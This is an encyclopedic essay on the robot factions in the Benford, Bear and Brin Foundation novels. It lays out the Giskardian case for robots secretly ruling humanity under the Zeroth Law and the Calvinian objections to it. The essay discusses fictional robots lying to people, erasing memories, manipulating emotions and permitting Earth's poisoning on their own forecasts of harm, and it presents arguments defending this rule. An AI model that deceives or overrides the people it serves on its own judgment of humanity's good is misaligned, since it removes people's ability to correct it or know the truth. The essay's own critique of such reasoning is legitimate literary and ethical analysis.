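# Calvinian and Giskardian Robots in the Second Foundation Trilogy

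## The three novels and the laws they took from Asimov

The Second Foundation Trilogy continues the Foundation series of science-fiction novels by Isaac Asimov, who died in 1992. Its three books are Gregory Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997), Greg Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) and David Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999). They take place tens of thousands of years from now, in a galaxy full of people who have forgotten that robots exist. Throughout that time, robots who look exactly like people have steered human affairs under the leadership of one very old robot, R. Daneel Olivaw (the "R." stands for "robot"). Most of the surviving robots follow Daneel, but some think that steering humanity is a crime against the people it is meant to protect. The two camps have fought over this for millennia without any human knowing.

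The Second Foundation Trilogy is sometimes confused with Asimov's earlier novel *Second Foundation* (1953) and with the Second Foundation, an organization in the story.

### The laws and their ranking

Both camps argue from rules that Asimov wrote for an earlier and at first quite separate series about robots. He set them out together in "Runaround", a short story of 1942, as an extract from a handbook of the year 2058. In substance they run as follows:

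1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor allow one to come to harm through inaction.
2. A robot must obey the orders human beings give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First Law or the Second.

A robot follows each law only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. It refuses an order to strike a bystander because the First Law outranks the Second. It obeys an order to walk into a furnace because the Second outranks the Third, although it would turn back if someone nearby needed rescuing. The inaction clause greatly broadens the First Law. Without it, a robot could stand by while a person drowned, but the clause requires the robot to step in whether or not anyone has asked for help.

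The laws are part of the structure of the "positronic" brain, the fictional device with which Asimov's robots think, so a robot cannot simply choose to break them. Their English wording only approximates what is built into the brain. Asimov was inconsistent about how essential the laws are to it. In the early stories they are safeguards that engineers can weaken, but in the later ones no one could build a working brain without them. In both, a robot that comes close to violating a law suffers for it, sometimes freezing and sometimes burning out. A robot that wants to do something the laws forbid must therefore become fully convinced that they permit it.

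In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots reason their way to a further law, which they number zero because they rank it above the First. The Zeroth Law forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to stand by while humanity suffers harm that the robot could prevent. Its wording follows the First Law but replaces the individual human with humanity. A robot that accepts it still follows the other three laws, which require it to protect each person, obey each person and preserve itself, except where humanity as a whole would suffer. Robots on Daneel's side therefore speak of Four Laws of Robotics, while their opponents count three.

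### One order under both sets of laws

Suppose a citizen of the Empire begins to suspect something, corners a robot and orders it to say whether robots run the Empire.

Under the Three Laws, when a human orders the robot to answer and it knows the answer, the Second Law forbids it to lie or stay silent. The only exception comes from the First Law, which applies if the answer would injure a human. If the citizen is merely curious, the robot finds no such injury and must say yes, even if it expects the citizen to bring a crowd to destroy it, because self-preservation ranks below obedience. No law protects the other robots whom the answer would expose.

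The First Law sometimes gives a robot reason to stay silent, for example if it foresees that its answer would start a riot in which people would be trampled. In Asimov's early story "Liar!" a mind-reading robot goes further and tells people comforting falsehoods, because it counts their disappointment as harm. But these reasons all concern injury to people, and they never permit the robot to injure the questioner to keep its secret.

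Under the Zeroth Law, the robot must first consider what would happen to humanity if the secret got out. If it expects the news to bring down the Empire and leave humanity worse off for centuries, the order to answer gives way, because the Second Law now ranks two places below the Zeroth. The robot may refuse to answer or lie, and the inaction clause arguably requires it to do one or the other. The citizen's own safety no longer settles the matter, since the First Law has also dropped a rank. If a lie would not be enough, the robot may remove the suspicion from the citizen's mind, provided it has the power, and in an extreme case it may do the citizen greater harm.

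The Zeroth Law alone does not require a robot to hide the truth from a citizen. A robot who accepted that law but thought the truth harmless to humanity would have to answer the citizen as promptly as any other robot. The decision depends on the robot's own forecast of harm, which the citizen cannot contest without first learning what the robot is hiding.

The case is plausible by the standards of the trilogy. In the first chapter of Bear's *Foundation and Chaos*, Seldon knows all about Daneel but could never tell another human being, because "Daneel had made sure of that." Seldon considers Daneel the best of friends but is also rather angry about the restrictions.

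### Giskard, Daneel and the ruin of Earth

The Giskardians take their name from R. Giskard Reventlov, a robot from the planet Aurora who can read and adjust minds, a secret he shares only with Daneel. The trilogy calls any human or robot with this ability "mentalic". Aurora's roboticists also built Daneel, the first robot whom nobody can tell from a man by looking. Asimov introduced him in *The Caves of Steel*, a detective story serialized in 1953, as the partner of a New York policeman named Elijah Baley. The two become friends over several cases. On his deathbed, Baley tells Daneel to think of a single human life as one thread in a tapestry, hoping to spare him the distress of watching a man die. Daneel thinks about the remark for nearly two centuries, and it leads him towards the Zeroth Law.

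The Zeroth Law is tested at the end of *Robots and Empire*. Earth's people have begun to settle the galaxy. Kelden Amadiro, an Auroran roboticist who hates them, and his younger colleague Levular Mandamus plan to speed up the natural radioactivity in Earth's crust until the planet is uninhabitable. Daneel and Giskard find the two men on Earth at the site of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The First Law bars the robots from attacking them, but Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law and damages Amadiro's mind.

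Mandamus explains that he wanted the poisoning of Earth to take many decades, while Amadiro wanted it done in years. Giskard has come to believe that humanity will stagnate unless it leaves its home world, so he lets the slow version go ahead and wipes Mandamus's memory of having done it. Giskard, the first robot to act for humanity as a whole, thus permits the loss of Earth based on his own estimate of what will be good for people not yet born.

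Giskard has broken the First Law for a benefit he cannot be certain of, and the strain of the decision destroys his brain. Before it fails, he passes his mentalic powers to Daneel. Asimov returned to the difficulty a year later in *Foundation and Earth*, where Daneel admits that the new law never worked well in practice because one can see and measure an injury to a person, whereas humanity is an abstraction. The split between the robots begins when Daneel takes up Giskard's law along with his powers, and other robots regard the law as a heresy.

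### The Empire, psychohistory and the two Foundations

The settlers' worlds eventually form a Galactic Empire of some twenty-five million planets. Its capital is Trantor, a planet almost entirely roofed in metal. Asimov modelled the Empire's decline on Edward Gibbon's history of Rome. His original Foundation stories, written in the 1940s, contain no robots. He merged the robot and Foundation series only in the 1980s, and the later novels reveal that Daneel helped to build the Empire and has served its emperors in disguise, most recently as First Minister Eto Demerzel. The dates are not entirely consistent. Brin refers to fifteen thousand years of imperial stability and Daneel is about twenty thousand years old, while Benford concedes in an afterword that no chronology reconciles all of Asimov's figures.

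Hari Seldon is a mathematician from the provincial planet Helicon who comes to Trantor as a young man. He develops psychohistory, a science for predicting the behaviour of very large populations. Asimov modelled it on the physics of gases, in which no one can predict the path of a single molecule but the pressure of the whole gas follows a simple law. Benford, a physicist, replaced this model with a theory of chaotic interactions. Seldon learns from psychohistory that the Empire will fall and that a dark age of thirty thousand years will follow. He cannot prevent the fall, but he thinks he can cut the dark age to a thousand years.

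Seldon uses two colonies to carry out his plan. The first, known as the Foundation, consists of about a hundred thousand exiles on Terminus, a poor planet at the galaxy's edge. The exiles believe they are there to compile an encyclopedia, but Seldon intends their colony to grow into a second Empire. The Second Foundation is a hidden group of psychohistorians and human mentalics who correct history whenever it strays from his plan.

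Seldon believes for much of his life that the plan is his own. Daneel has encouraged it from the start, but he also has a hidden plan. He has founded Gaia, a planet on which people, animals and even rocks share one mind, and he means to extend that mind to the whole galaxy, creating Galaxia. In the Asimov novels set latest, about five centuries after Seldon's death, Golan Trevize chooses Galaxia over a second Empire run by either Foundation. Psychohistory would then have served only to hold civilization together until Galaxia formed.

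### The agreement of 1995

In 1995 Benford, Bear and Brin signed with the publisher HarperCollins and the Asimov estate to write new Foundation novels. The date comes from the introduction to *Building on Isaac Asimov’s Foundation* (Bear, Benford and Brin, 1997), the transcript of a panel the three gave at the University of California, Riverside, in April 1996. In *El temor de la Fundación*, the Spanish edition of the first novel, Benford (1997) credits the idea to Asimov's widow, Janet, and Ralph Vicinanza, the agent for his literary estate. Benford turned them down because he was busy with physics and other books, but he kept thinking about the idea for half a year and then called Vicinanza back. Brin also refused at first.

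The three novelists agreed on a common set of ideas and an order for the books. Benford would write about Seldon as a fairly young man, Bear about his later life just before his trial, and Brin about his last weeks. As Brin explained to the audience at Riverside, they had to be faithful to the events in Asimov's books but not to everything a character says, since characters may be repeating hearsay or may have a personal interest in the matter. They applied the same rule to one another's novels.

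This practical arrangement among novelists has a large effect on the robots' quarrel. Much of what Asimov's readers know about Daneel's motives comes from Daneel. A later writer may contradict his explanation of why his rule is good for people, because it is testimony, but may not undo the ruin of Earth, which is a fact. The arrangement also fixes the outcome, because Daneel is alive and still at work on the Moon in *Foundation and Earth*. As the fan site Asimov Reviews notes in its review of *Foundation and Chaos*, he was always going to beat the robots who opposed him. The new novels could show that he was wrong but could not have him lose, so a Calvinian defeat in the plot is poor evidence that the Calvinians had the worse argument.

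### The three plots

*Foundation's Fear* appeared in March 1997. It is set between the first two parts of Asimov's *Forward the Foundation*, when Seldon is about forty. Daneel has given up the role of Demerzel, and the Emperor Cleon wants Seldon as First Minister in his place. Betan Lamurk also wants the post, and attempts on Seldon's life drive him off Trantor with his wife, Dors Venabili, a robot whom Daneel assigned to guard him. On the planet Panucopia, the couple project their minds into chimpanzees, partly for research, and an assassin hunts them there. Meanwhile, computer simulations of Voltaire and Joan of Arc escape into Trantor's data network. They find alien minds hiding in it, the remnant of the species that robots destroyed to make the galaxy safe for human settlement. The aliens take revenge on some of Daneel's robots. Seldon makes a deal with the aliens and becomes First Minister.

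In the book's opening scene, Daneel tells Dors that he cares about the Empire only so far as it safeguards humanity. When she asks what humanity needs safeguarding from, he says it is humanity itself. Near the end, Seldon notices that the successes he thought he had improvised have all suited Daneel, and he wonders whether a robot could have predicted him so exactly. The thought disturbs him, and he puts it aside until he has finished with psychohistory.

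*Foundation and Chaos* followed early in 1998. It retells the period of "The Psychohistorians", the opening story of Asimov's first Foundation book, in which the Empire tries Seldon for treason and banishes his followers to Terminus. Seldon is now old and wants this sentence. Bear adds people and robots who might disrupt the trial. Lodovik Trema, a trusted lieutenant of Daneel, is caught in a neutrino storm when a starship's jump goes wrong, and the Three Laws apparently vanish from his brain. A courtier, Farad Sinter, believes the old legends about robots meddling in human affairs and tries to prove them with the help of Vara Liso, a powerful and unstable mentalic. Another mentalic, a young woman named Klia Asgar, is fleeing Sinter's men. Robots opposed to Daneel decide they must stop Seldon, but they fail, and the exiles go to Terminus on schedule.

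*Foundation's Triumph* came out in May 1999 and begins about a year after the previous novel, with Seldon in a wheelchair and his work done. Horis Antic, a minor imperial soil official, has noticed that the soils of many planets follow a pattern that seems to match Seldon's equations, and Seldon travels with him to find out why. Rebels seize their ship. They come from Ktlina, a world undergoing a chaos plague, the trilogy's term for an outbreak of intense creativity that ends in violent collapse. The rebels show Seldon a fleet of ancient vessels carrying archives of the human past, and robots then destroy the archives with his permission. Meanwhile, Lodovik gives Dors the preserved head of Giskard. From its memories she learns how the Zeroth Law came about, and this breaks her loyalty to Daneel. The factions converge on the ruined Earth, where one group of Calvinians hopes to send Seldon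 forward in time to judge what Daneel has made of humanity. Daneel and Seldon's granddaughter Wanda prevent it, and Daneel and Seldon, old friends, talk for the last time.

### Where the faction names come from

Brin used both names at the 1996 panel, before any of the novels was in print. He called the robots who accept the Zeroth Law "Giskardian" and planned to introduce a weaker group of fugitives who called themselves Calvinian after Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist of Asimov's earliest robot stories. The Calvinians reject the idea that a machine might protect humanity as a whole, although Calvin was the first to describe it, in Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict".

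Benford's novel probably did not introduce the names "Giskardian" and "Calvinian". The publisher's blurb on the Spanish edition describes a clash between Giskardian and Calvinian robots, but Benford uses neither word in the opening chapter, the closing ones or the afterword. Reviewers' plot summaries of *Foundation's Fear* mention aliens, simulations and chimpanzees, but no division among the robots. Asimov Reviews credits Bear with the idea of an organized group of robots opposed to Daneel, and the Calvinians first act as a party in Bear's book. They are already known by the start of Brin's *Foundation's Triumph*, in which Dors recalls that Daneel's forces captured thirty of them the year before and sent them away to be converted to the Zeroth Law. Brin also uses "giskardian" for the mentalic powers that Daneel inherited, so a robot such as Dors can belong to the Giskardian party without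 having giskardian powers.

The Giskardians hold that a robot's duty to humanity outranks its duties to the people in front of it, so it may deceive, disobey and even harm them when it judges that humanity will be better off. The Calvinians hold that robots have no such duty and owe living people protection, obedience and the truth about their own past.

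## The Giskardian case for ruling humanity in secret

Daneel's existence is a secret, so he seldom has to defend what he does. In *Foundation's Triumph* he explains his policy of secret rule to Zun Lurrin, a robot who may one day succeed him, in a series of talks on Eos, the hidden world where his robots go for repair. Zun already accepts the Zeroth Law and no human is listening, so Daneel does not need to soften the policy, as he might with Seldon, whose work he depends on. But he does need to explain the reasons behind it, because a successor would have to apply it for centuries, in situations that neither robot can foresee.

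Those reasons are scattered over the three novels. Put in order, they make a fairly tight argument:

1. Humanity as a whole can come to harm, and this harm is more than the sum of injuries to particular people.
2. Robots can foresee some of that harm and prevent it.
3. The Zeroth Law forbids a robot to stand by while it happens.
4. People who knew that robots were guiding them would resist, or the knowledge itself would damage them.

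It follows that robots must guide humanity and must hide the fact that they are doing so.

### From the Zeroth Law to secret rule

Humanity can be harmed even when no individual is. If every generation had slightly fewer children than the one before, no one would be injured and a robot with only the Three Laws would find nothing to prevent, yet humanity would eventually die out. Similarly, nearly all the victims of the dark age that Seldon forecasts have not yet been born. Even when Giskard's memories turn Dors against Daneel, she still thinks that on this point the early Calvinians were, in Brin's words, "simply wrong, and Daneel was right." She is upset that Daneel and Giskard consulted no human being.

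Asimov had already set out most of the Giskardian programme, on the scale of one planet, in "The Evitable Conflict". In that story, huge immobile computers called the Machines run the world's economy and quietly arrange small misfortunes for people who want to get rid of the Machines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry observes that this technically violates the First Law, though the harm is very small. The Machines also keep their actions secret because, as Susan Calvin explains, the truth would hurt people's pride.

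The claim that robots can foresee harm rests mainly on their record. Rao points out in *The First Law of Psychohistory* that in Asimov's canon psychohistory begins long before Seldon, with Giskard's search for "Laws of Humanics" to match the laws of robotics. The robots then designed an Empire that lasted fifteen thousand years. In the panel discussion of Bear and colleagues, Brin argued that they could hardly have managed this without some psychohistory of their own. Daneel has also had twenty thousand years to learn from the results of policies, which human statesmen usually don't live to see. And robots don't need to predict the future in detail to foresee harm, just as a doctor can recognise arsenic as dangerous without knowing how long a patient will live.

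The Giskardian case also rests on the ban on inaction. Brin (2018), in *Re-Discovering Adam Smith*, compares Asimov's laws to a Russian nesting doll, with the Zeroth Law as the outermost doll. A robot who accepts that law can never merely watch humanity come to harm. Unlike an emperor who is tired of power, Daneel cannot abdicate while he believes that people would suffer for it. Bear, in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, calls him a tragic figure who would hardly welcome his burdens but, being a robot, must serve forever. The Giskardians therefore need only show that giving up secret rule would be worse than keeping it, even if secret rule is unattractive.

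One reason for the robots to rule in secret is that humans might revolt if they knew. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, an essay on the whole series, describes the robots' government as a benevolent despotism that interferes as little as it can, but adds that the humans who hear about it tend to find it oppressive anyway. A more technical reason, which Brin (2023) takes from a reader of his blog in *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox*, is that once people learn of an accurate forecast about themselves, they act on it and the forecast fails. *Marx and the Seldon paradox* (2025), a blog post that quotes Brin, gives this as the reason Seldon's methods stay hidden from the galaxy's population.

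Brin's own example counts against secrecy, though. Karl Marx published his prediction that capitalism would impoverish workers until they revolted. Franklin Roosevelt and other rich Americans took the danger seriously and shared enough of their wealth to prevent it. The forecast failed because the people it concerned could act on it, which is the best outcome for a forecast of disaster. So the paradox shows that disclosure would spoil the robots' calculations, but not that it would hurt anyone.

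A Giskardian could point out that, as Brin's reader continues the story, the danger later faded, the rich stopped believing in it and the reforms were undone. On that view, a public warning works only while people are still frightened. A stronger answer would be the Giskardians' own belief that some kinds of knowledge drive whole planets mad.

### An empire built to stay still

The robots designed the Empire accordingly. Brin thinks it resembles imperial China much more than Rome. He told the audience of Bear and colleagues that, from Giskard's point of view, imperial China was the most stable period in human history. He credited it with conservative values, honest eunuchs, a civil service chosen on merit and a class system based on human nature as it was. Brin worked out a galactic society on these lines and e-mailed it to Benford, who tidied the prose and put it into the first hundred pages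 of *Foundation's Fear*.

Everyone in the Empire belongs to one of five orders. The citizens are ordinary people and the gentry are the local aristocrats. Both have many children and compete for rank in the old way, since the robots know they could never suppress those drives. The gentry believe they are in charge, but the bureaucrats, called Greys after their uniforms, do the governing. Greys are meant to be disciplined, honest and unimaginative. In Brin's novel, young Greys train in monkish dormitories on Trantor, then go out to administer the provinces.

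Gifted people could upset such a system, so it has two more orders to contain them. The meritocrats, who include scholars like Seldon, wear academic gowns, pay guild dues and fight over whose idea is bigger. The eccentrics are artists and individualists. The Empire offers them honours to draw them out, then separates them from everyone else. It discourages both orders from having children. Each order thus has a contest that its members can win without changing the Empire, as when a nobleman humiliates a rival or a professor demolishes a colleague's argument.

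The dislike of novelty extends to ordinary speech. Seldon calls Horis Antic's amateur theory "innovative" to be kind, then reflects that many imperial citizens would take the word as an insult. The law also bans ancient archives and simulated people. Anyone who could build a robot might recognise one, and Brin told the Riverside audience that such a society had to suppress the invention of robots absolutely.

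Some kinds of unrest, however, hardly trouble the people who manage this system. Seldon crushed revolutions as First Minister, but in Brin's novel his followers are about to start several at the galaxy's edge. Ambitious local gentry will lead these revolts in the hope of becoming kings, and the revolts fit Seldon's equations because greed for power is old and predictable. The Empire was never built to cope with people who want to live in some new way.

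In a January 2015 essay on Asimov's universe, Brin presents robots as the solution to a problem with Seldon's Second Foundation, which would leave humanity under a hereditary caste with psychic powers. Mark Olson's review of *Foundation's Triumph* compares the Second Foundation's members to Plato's philosopher-kings, wise rulers whom nobody elects. Robots have no offspring, so, like court eunuchs, they cannot plot to turn their own families into lords. That removes one of the most common motives for misrule.

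History makes the comparison less comforting. Chinese eunuchs sometimes adopted heirs, and Cao Cao, the warlord whose son founded the Wei dynasty in 220, was a eunuch's grandson by adoption. Eunuchs also died, which gave others a chance at their power. Daneel has been in office for about twenty thousand years, has never needed a dynasty and is now choosing his own successor on Eos. In the same essay, Brin reaches the uneasy conclusion that the servants have memory and will, while the masters have forgotten their past and have no control over their future.

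### The chaos plague

Giskardian robots believe that their human masters suffer from an illness that strikes whole planets at a time. A world that has been quiet for centuries fills with new art, ideas and inventions, and its people become very sure of themselves. Admirers call this a renaissance until violence breaks out.

In Brin's novel, Seldon keeps a chart of these outbreaks, and three of them trouble him most. On Sark, experts bragged about the wonders of their new society until it collapsed. The outbreak on Madder Loss grew so strong that it threatened to spread through the entire galaxy, then abruptly ended. Santanni's ended in riots and rebellion, which killed Seldon's adopted son, Raych. Raych's wife and baby daughter fled on a refugee ship and disappeared, and Seldon is still paying detectives to look for them.

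Sark is the most useful of these cases to a Giskardian because the damage spread. Its experts revived the Joan of Arc and Voltaire who later got loose on Trantor, working from a half-burned archive. In Benford's novel, the capital loses its Junin Sector, and its working machines, the tiktoks, almost starve the planet. A recovered piece of the human past thus helped to wreck one world and endanger another, which is what the ban on archives exists to prevent. But Seldon, a friend of the robots, had ordered the revival, so the episode is poor evidence that ordinary people are the ones who cannot be trusted with old knowledge.

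Outbreaks of chaos were rare in the Empire's early days and have grown steadily worse in recent generations. A law that Seldon introduced as First Minister held them down only for a time. Seldon learns from an ancient children's encyclopedia that Earth went through several periods of chaos long before the Empire, and that one of them produced the first robots who look human. The book would have baffled most of the children he grew up with, so its readers must have been clever, yet their civilization dissolved into madness and forgot its own history. Intelligence therefore seems to be no protection against chaos, although Seldon's copy of the encyclopedia was a present from Daneel, who has a stake in the matter.

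The Giskardians blame an infection. Asimov Reviews summarises the idea as a virus, or something like one, that lives in the human population and limits its ability to make spectacular technical progress. Publishers Weekly calls chaos "a mental disease afflicting all humanity". If the diagnosis is right, the Empire's dullness acts as a quarantine, because a society that rewards routine gives the disease fewer chances to break out. The diagnosis also gives the Giskardians an answer to the example of Marx. A warning helps people who can think clearly about it, but chaos attacks that ability, so the Giskardians can argue for protecting humanity without its consent.

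The robots also control people's emotions directly, using devices they have put into orbit around every inhabited world. Asimov Reviews finds it hard to believe that nobody has noticed these devices in tens of millennia. Seldon may have noticed their effects, however. His equations contain stable states that he cannot explain, and the devices are an obvious possible cause. These states damp down forces that should tear his models apart, and they vanish whenever he gets close to understanding them.

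The novels leave room for other explanations of chaos, but a Giskardian who accepts the infection as the cause faces a worsening emergency as the Empire, the only treatment so far, collapses.

### Psychohistory as a stopgap and Galaxia as the cure

The quarantine protects people from chaos without curing them, and it is starting to fail. When the Emperor exhibits new art by the Eccentric Order, one of Seldon's colleagues attends to measure the decadence. The mathematicians already know that creativity is at a historic low, and chaos is also spreading. At the panel of Bear and colleagues, Brin took such signs to mean that people were outgrowing the Empire. In his view, the robots had kept humanity in a nice crib for fifteen thousand years, and now it was time to grow up. Daneel concludes that he needs a better means of protection, and something to hold civilization together until it is ready.

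Seldon's plan serves the second purpose. Early in Brin's novel, Seldon reviews its weaknesses. He expects an accident to knock it off course at some point in the next thousand years. The Second Foundation is supposed to correct the course, but to become strong enough, its psychohistorians must marry into families of mentalics, which may create an "aristocracy of mentalic demigods". Even if the plan succeeded, a Giskardian would face another problem, because the citizens of a Second Empire would carry the same disease as those of the first.

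*Forward and Backward with the Foundation* estimates that Seldon's predictions hold for less than three hundred years, and that the Second Foundation then keeps a revised plan going for another two hundred. This is a failure for a thousand-year plan but about right for a stopgap, since Trevize chooses Galaxia roughly five centuries after Seldon's death. Psychohistory needs huge numbers of separate people, which Galaxia would not have. Seldon already understands that Daneel's plan will use his own for a while and then make psychohistory "meaningless".

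A robot has good reasons to regard Galaxia as a cure. Brin's 2015 essay says that Galaxia would appeal to Daneel because it would eliminate the quarrelsome individualism that keeps causing violence and chaos. It would also restore humanity's memory and its authority over robots, and Daneel could lay down his burden. In principle, Galaxia would end both the danger and the secrecy, so the robots' long rule would have been a temporary measure, justified by humanity's illness.

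Daneel may already be preparing for a shared mind when *Foundation's Triumph* opens. He has sent Dors to the planet Smushell to settle Klia Asgar and her husband, Brann, as minor gentry and to encourage them to have as many babies as possible. Both are exceptionally powerful mentalics. Dors finds Daneel's reasons unclear, but a shared mind would presumably need people who can touch other minds.

*Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) treats the merger as the final stage of a unification that runs through Asimov's late fiction, and notes that his characters accept it as the natural course of history. Brin was more suspicious. At the panel of Bear and colleagues, he traced the idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who imagined humanity merging into a godhead. He called Gaia "a robot's idea of deification for humankind", simple and predictable, with robots still guiding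 people in secret. He was then planning a line in which Daneel tells Seldon that since humans are so determined to become gods, the robots will design a godhood for them. If robots do keep guiding people after the merger, the regency has no end, and Zun would be taking on a permanent job.

### What a robot can know about humanity

The Giskardian case depends on the robots being right about what harms humanity, and this is its weakest point. To apply the Zeroth Law, a robot must compare two possible futures of the entire galaxy, but it can observe only the one it chooses. Daneel can't check how humanity would have fared if he had left it alone for fifteen thousand years. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* raises a similar doubt about when psychohistory, as Seldon's circle used it, stopped being unproved speculation and could support strong moral claims. It adds that Christians and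 Communists have also believed that being right about history entitled them to do as they liked with anyone in the way.

Before writing his novel, Brin made a sharper objection, telling the audience of Bear and colleagues that the Three Laws are "lousy for controlling robots once they become smart enough to be lawyers". Such robots will interpret the laws as they please, and the Zeroth Law permits anything they can rationalise as being in humanity's long-term interest.

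The positronic brain makes this worse, since a robot that wants to do something forbidden must first convince itself that the laws allow it. A simple robot fails and freezes, but a clever one finds an argument, which is easier when the law is vague. The Zeroth Law depends on two very vague words, "humanity" and "harm". Because every other law is subordinate to it, a successful argument about the Zeroth Law can override all the protections that a particular person had.

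The actions of the two robots who devised the law support Brin's view. Giskard let Earth become radioactive because he believed that humanity would stagnate if it stayed there. Daneel, who follows the same law and has Giskard's powers, has discouraged invention for fifteen thousand years because he believes that it leads to madness. Perhaps each was right in his time, since a species on a handful of worlds faces different dangers from one on twenty-five million. But both relied on their forecasts, not the law, to decide whether stagnation was the harm or the remedy.

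Dors provides a smaller example on her way to meet Lodovik in Brin's novel. She reasons that because Lodovik no longer has any laws in his brain, his private ethics might lead him at any moment to harm people, even Hari, so the First and Zeroth Laws compel her to act. The narrator calls this reasoning "logical, impeccable". It is based only on harm that Lodovik might do, and Dors is fighting on his side before the book ends.

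A robot could also reason honestly and still consistently err towards safety. Elisabeth Carey, reviewing for NESFA, a science-fiction association in New England, argues that Daneel seeks the safest path for the species when he ought to seek the best one, and that his laws leave him unable to tell the two apart. The wording of the laws supports Carey. They mention harm, obedience and survival but not discovery or happiness, so a robot comparing a dull, safe future with a risky, splendid one can assess the risk much more easily than the splendour. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* also finds it odd that Asimov's robots never fully understand human feeling. It argues that people need emotions partly because they can reason their way to any conclusion.

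The best Giskardian reply is that anyone who follows a law must interpret it. The robot in "Liar!" had only the Three Laws, and it decided for itself that disappointment counted as harm. Bear accepts that the Zeroth Law encourages robots to interpret their circumstances, and infers that they must have the equivalent of a conscience. There is evidence that they do. The decision about Earth destroyed Giskard's brain, a penalty no human lawyer faces. The robots also do not profit from their conclusions. They still feel the pull of the Second Law and would prefer a human order for what they do, although whether they ever obtained a proper one is disputed.

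Daneel can also say that he has spent thousands of years trying to make the Zeroth Law less vague, which he would not have done if he wanted a law he could bend at will. Psychohistory was one attempt, since it offered a way to calculate harm to very large populations. Galaxia is a more drastic one. In Asimov's *Foundation and Earth*, Daneel explains that if humanity became a single organism, it would be a concrete object that a robot could deal with.

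This defends Daneel's honesty well but does less to show that his forecasts are correct. Uncertainty caused the strain that destroyed Giskard, and a robot wholly confident in a mistaken forecast would feel no such strain. Over twenty thousand years, robots who could not convince themselves would tend to break down or change sides, leaving the most easily convinced in charge. Galaxia might allow robots to measure harm to humanity once it exists, but they have to prepare it, and steer people towards it, using the same kind of estimate that Giskard made about Earth.

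## The Calvinian case for obeying people and telling them the truth

At the 1996 panel of Bear and colleagues, three years before his own novel came out, Brin described the robots who oppose Daneel. He called the Giskardians heretics with a "new testament" and said their heresy needed a counter-reformation. His Calvinians would come from Solaria, one of the first planets that people settled from Earth, and they would be terrified of Daneel. They would worship Susan Calvin and believe that people should have authority over their own lives and know the truth about their past, and that robots should obey people.

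### Heretics and an older faith

The religious comparison is partly a joke on Susan Calvin's surname, and it doesn't fit neatly. John Calvin, the Geneva theologian, helped lead the Reformation, and the Counter-Reformation was the Catholic Church's campaign against people like him. Brin also compared his fugitives to Jews who had kept the old religion through fifteen thousand years on the run. But all these comparisons involve a community in which some members add to a sacred text and the rest refuse to accept the addition. The Book of Deuteronomy forbids the Israelites to add to the commandments, and the Calvinians take much the same view of the Three Laws.

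The comparison makes the quarrel about authority. Giskardians defend the Zeroth Law by its results, such as a stable Empire and fewer outbreaks of chaos. A Calvinian can accept those results and still object, because even a robot with perfect foresight would have no more right than any other to write itself a new law. This helps explain why fifteen thousand years of imperial peace did not persuade the Calvinians.

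By the time of *Foundation's Triumph*, the Giskardians have ruled for so long that they have become the orthodox party, and Brin calls the Calvinians "heretical" when he writes from Dors's point of view. Dors carries an illegal copy of the simulated Joan of Arc. Although a church court condemned the historical Joan as a heretic, the simulation supports the orthodox side. She calls Dors an angel and regards Daneel as a true apostle. When Dors hesitates over meeting an enemy, Joan urges her to trust her faith in the Zeroth Law.

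Unlike theologians, who cannot simply ask God what he meant by a commandment, the robots could ask human beings, who wrote their laws and still live throughout the galaxy. Unfortunately, humans have forgotten that they ever had robots. Even Seldon first comes across Susan Calvin's name in the ancient children's encyclopedia that Daneel gives him.

Conversion is also more literal for robots, since Daneel's side sends its prisoners to a secret repair world to be converted. A Calvinian could fairly say that spreading a law this way does not amount to winning an argument for it.

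### Who may change a robot's laws

The Calvinian case begins with the purpose of the laws, which people devised to control robots. The laws cannot do that if robots are free to rewrite them. Giskard and Daneel worked out the Zeroth Law between themselves and then acted on it. Fandom's *Robot Civil Wars*, a page on a fan-written wiki, points out that their addition also changed the First Law, which no longer applies where it conflicts with the Zeroth. Every human being therefore lost a guarantee without being told.

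A Giskardian might reply that the two robots added nothing, since a law that protects every human being must already protect humanity. Calvinians answer that a rule's implications cannot cancel the rule. If no robot may injure any person, then no robot may injure all people, but it doesn't follow that a robot may injure one person to help the others.

Susan Calvin's own views fit this position awkwardly. In "The Evitable Conflict", she tells Stephen Byerley, the world's chief executive, that the Machines now control humanity's future. He finds this horrible, and she suggests that it may be wonderful. The Calvinians can at least say that in her day two people, one of them the highest official on Earth, knew what the Machines were doing and discussed it. Nobody in the Empire could have that conversation.

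The Calvinians' second complaint is that the Zeroth Law replaces a person with an abstraction. Daneel accepts that humanity is an abstraction, but he treats this as a problem of measurement. Calvinians also object that an abstraction cannot correct a robot. A woman under a robot's protection can tell it to stop. Her order gives the robot reason to think it has misunderstood her, and the Second Law makes it obey unless she is in danger. Humanity cannot give an order or point out a mistake, so a robot that serves humanity is guided only by its own idea of what humanity needs.

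Such a robot is no longer a servant. A butler who hides the wine because his employer drinks too much oversteps, but he is still a servant. If he also decides what his employer may read, where he will live and what he will believe about his own family, he has taken control of the household. At the panel of Bear and colleagues, Brin said that under the robots "we're allowed to cut our own meat, and think we're in charge." Daneel takes no luxuries for himself, but that does not answer the objection that he makes the choices.

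The duty to tell the truth needs a separate argument, because none of the Three Laws mentions honesty. It follows most easily from obedience. People can give orders only to robots they know about. A disguised robot in the Empire may go for centuries without disobeying an order about robots, because nobody knows enough to ask about them. The robot formally keeps the Second Law, but its secrecy gives people almost no chance to use that law. Suppressing history has the same effect, since people who have never heard that robots once served their ancestors will not wonder where the robots went.

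The First Law may also give robots a reason to be honest. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012), a blog post on Asimov's fiction, observes that lying harms people by depriving them of the truth. But it adds that the truth sometimes hurts too, and that this contradiction destroys the mind-reading robot of "Liar!". The First Law therefore supports honesty only when a robot expects the truth to do less harm than the lie. Because a Giskardian can always dispute that estimate, obedience gives the Calvinians a stronger argument for honesty.

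### The robot wars

Robots can make war on each other because none of the Three Laws protects one robot from another. A Calvinian may destroy a Giskardian, as long as no person gets hurt and no person has forbidden it.

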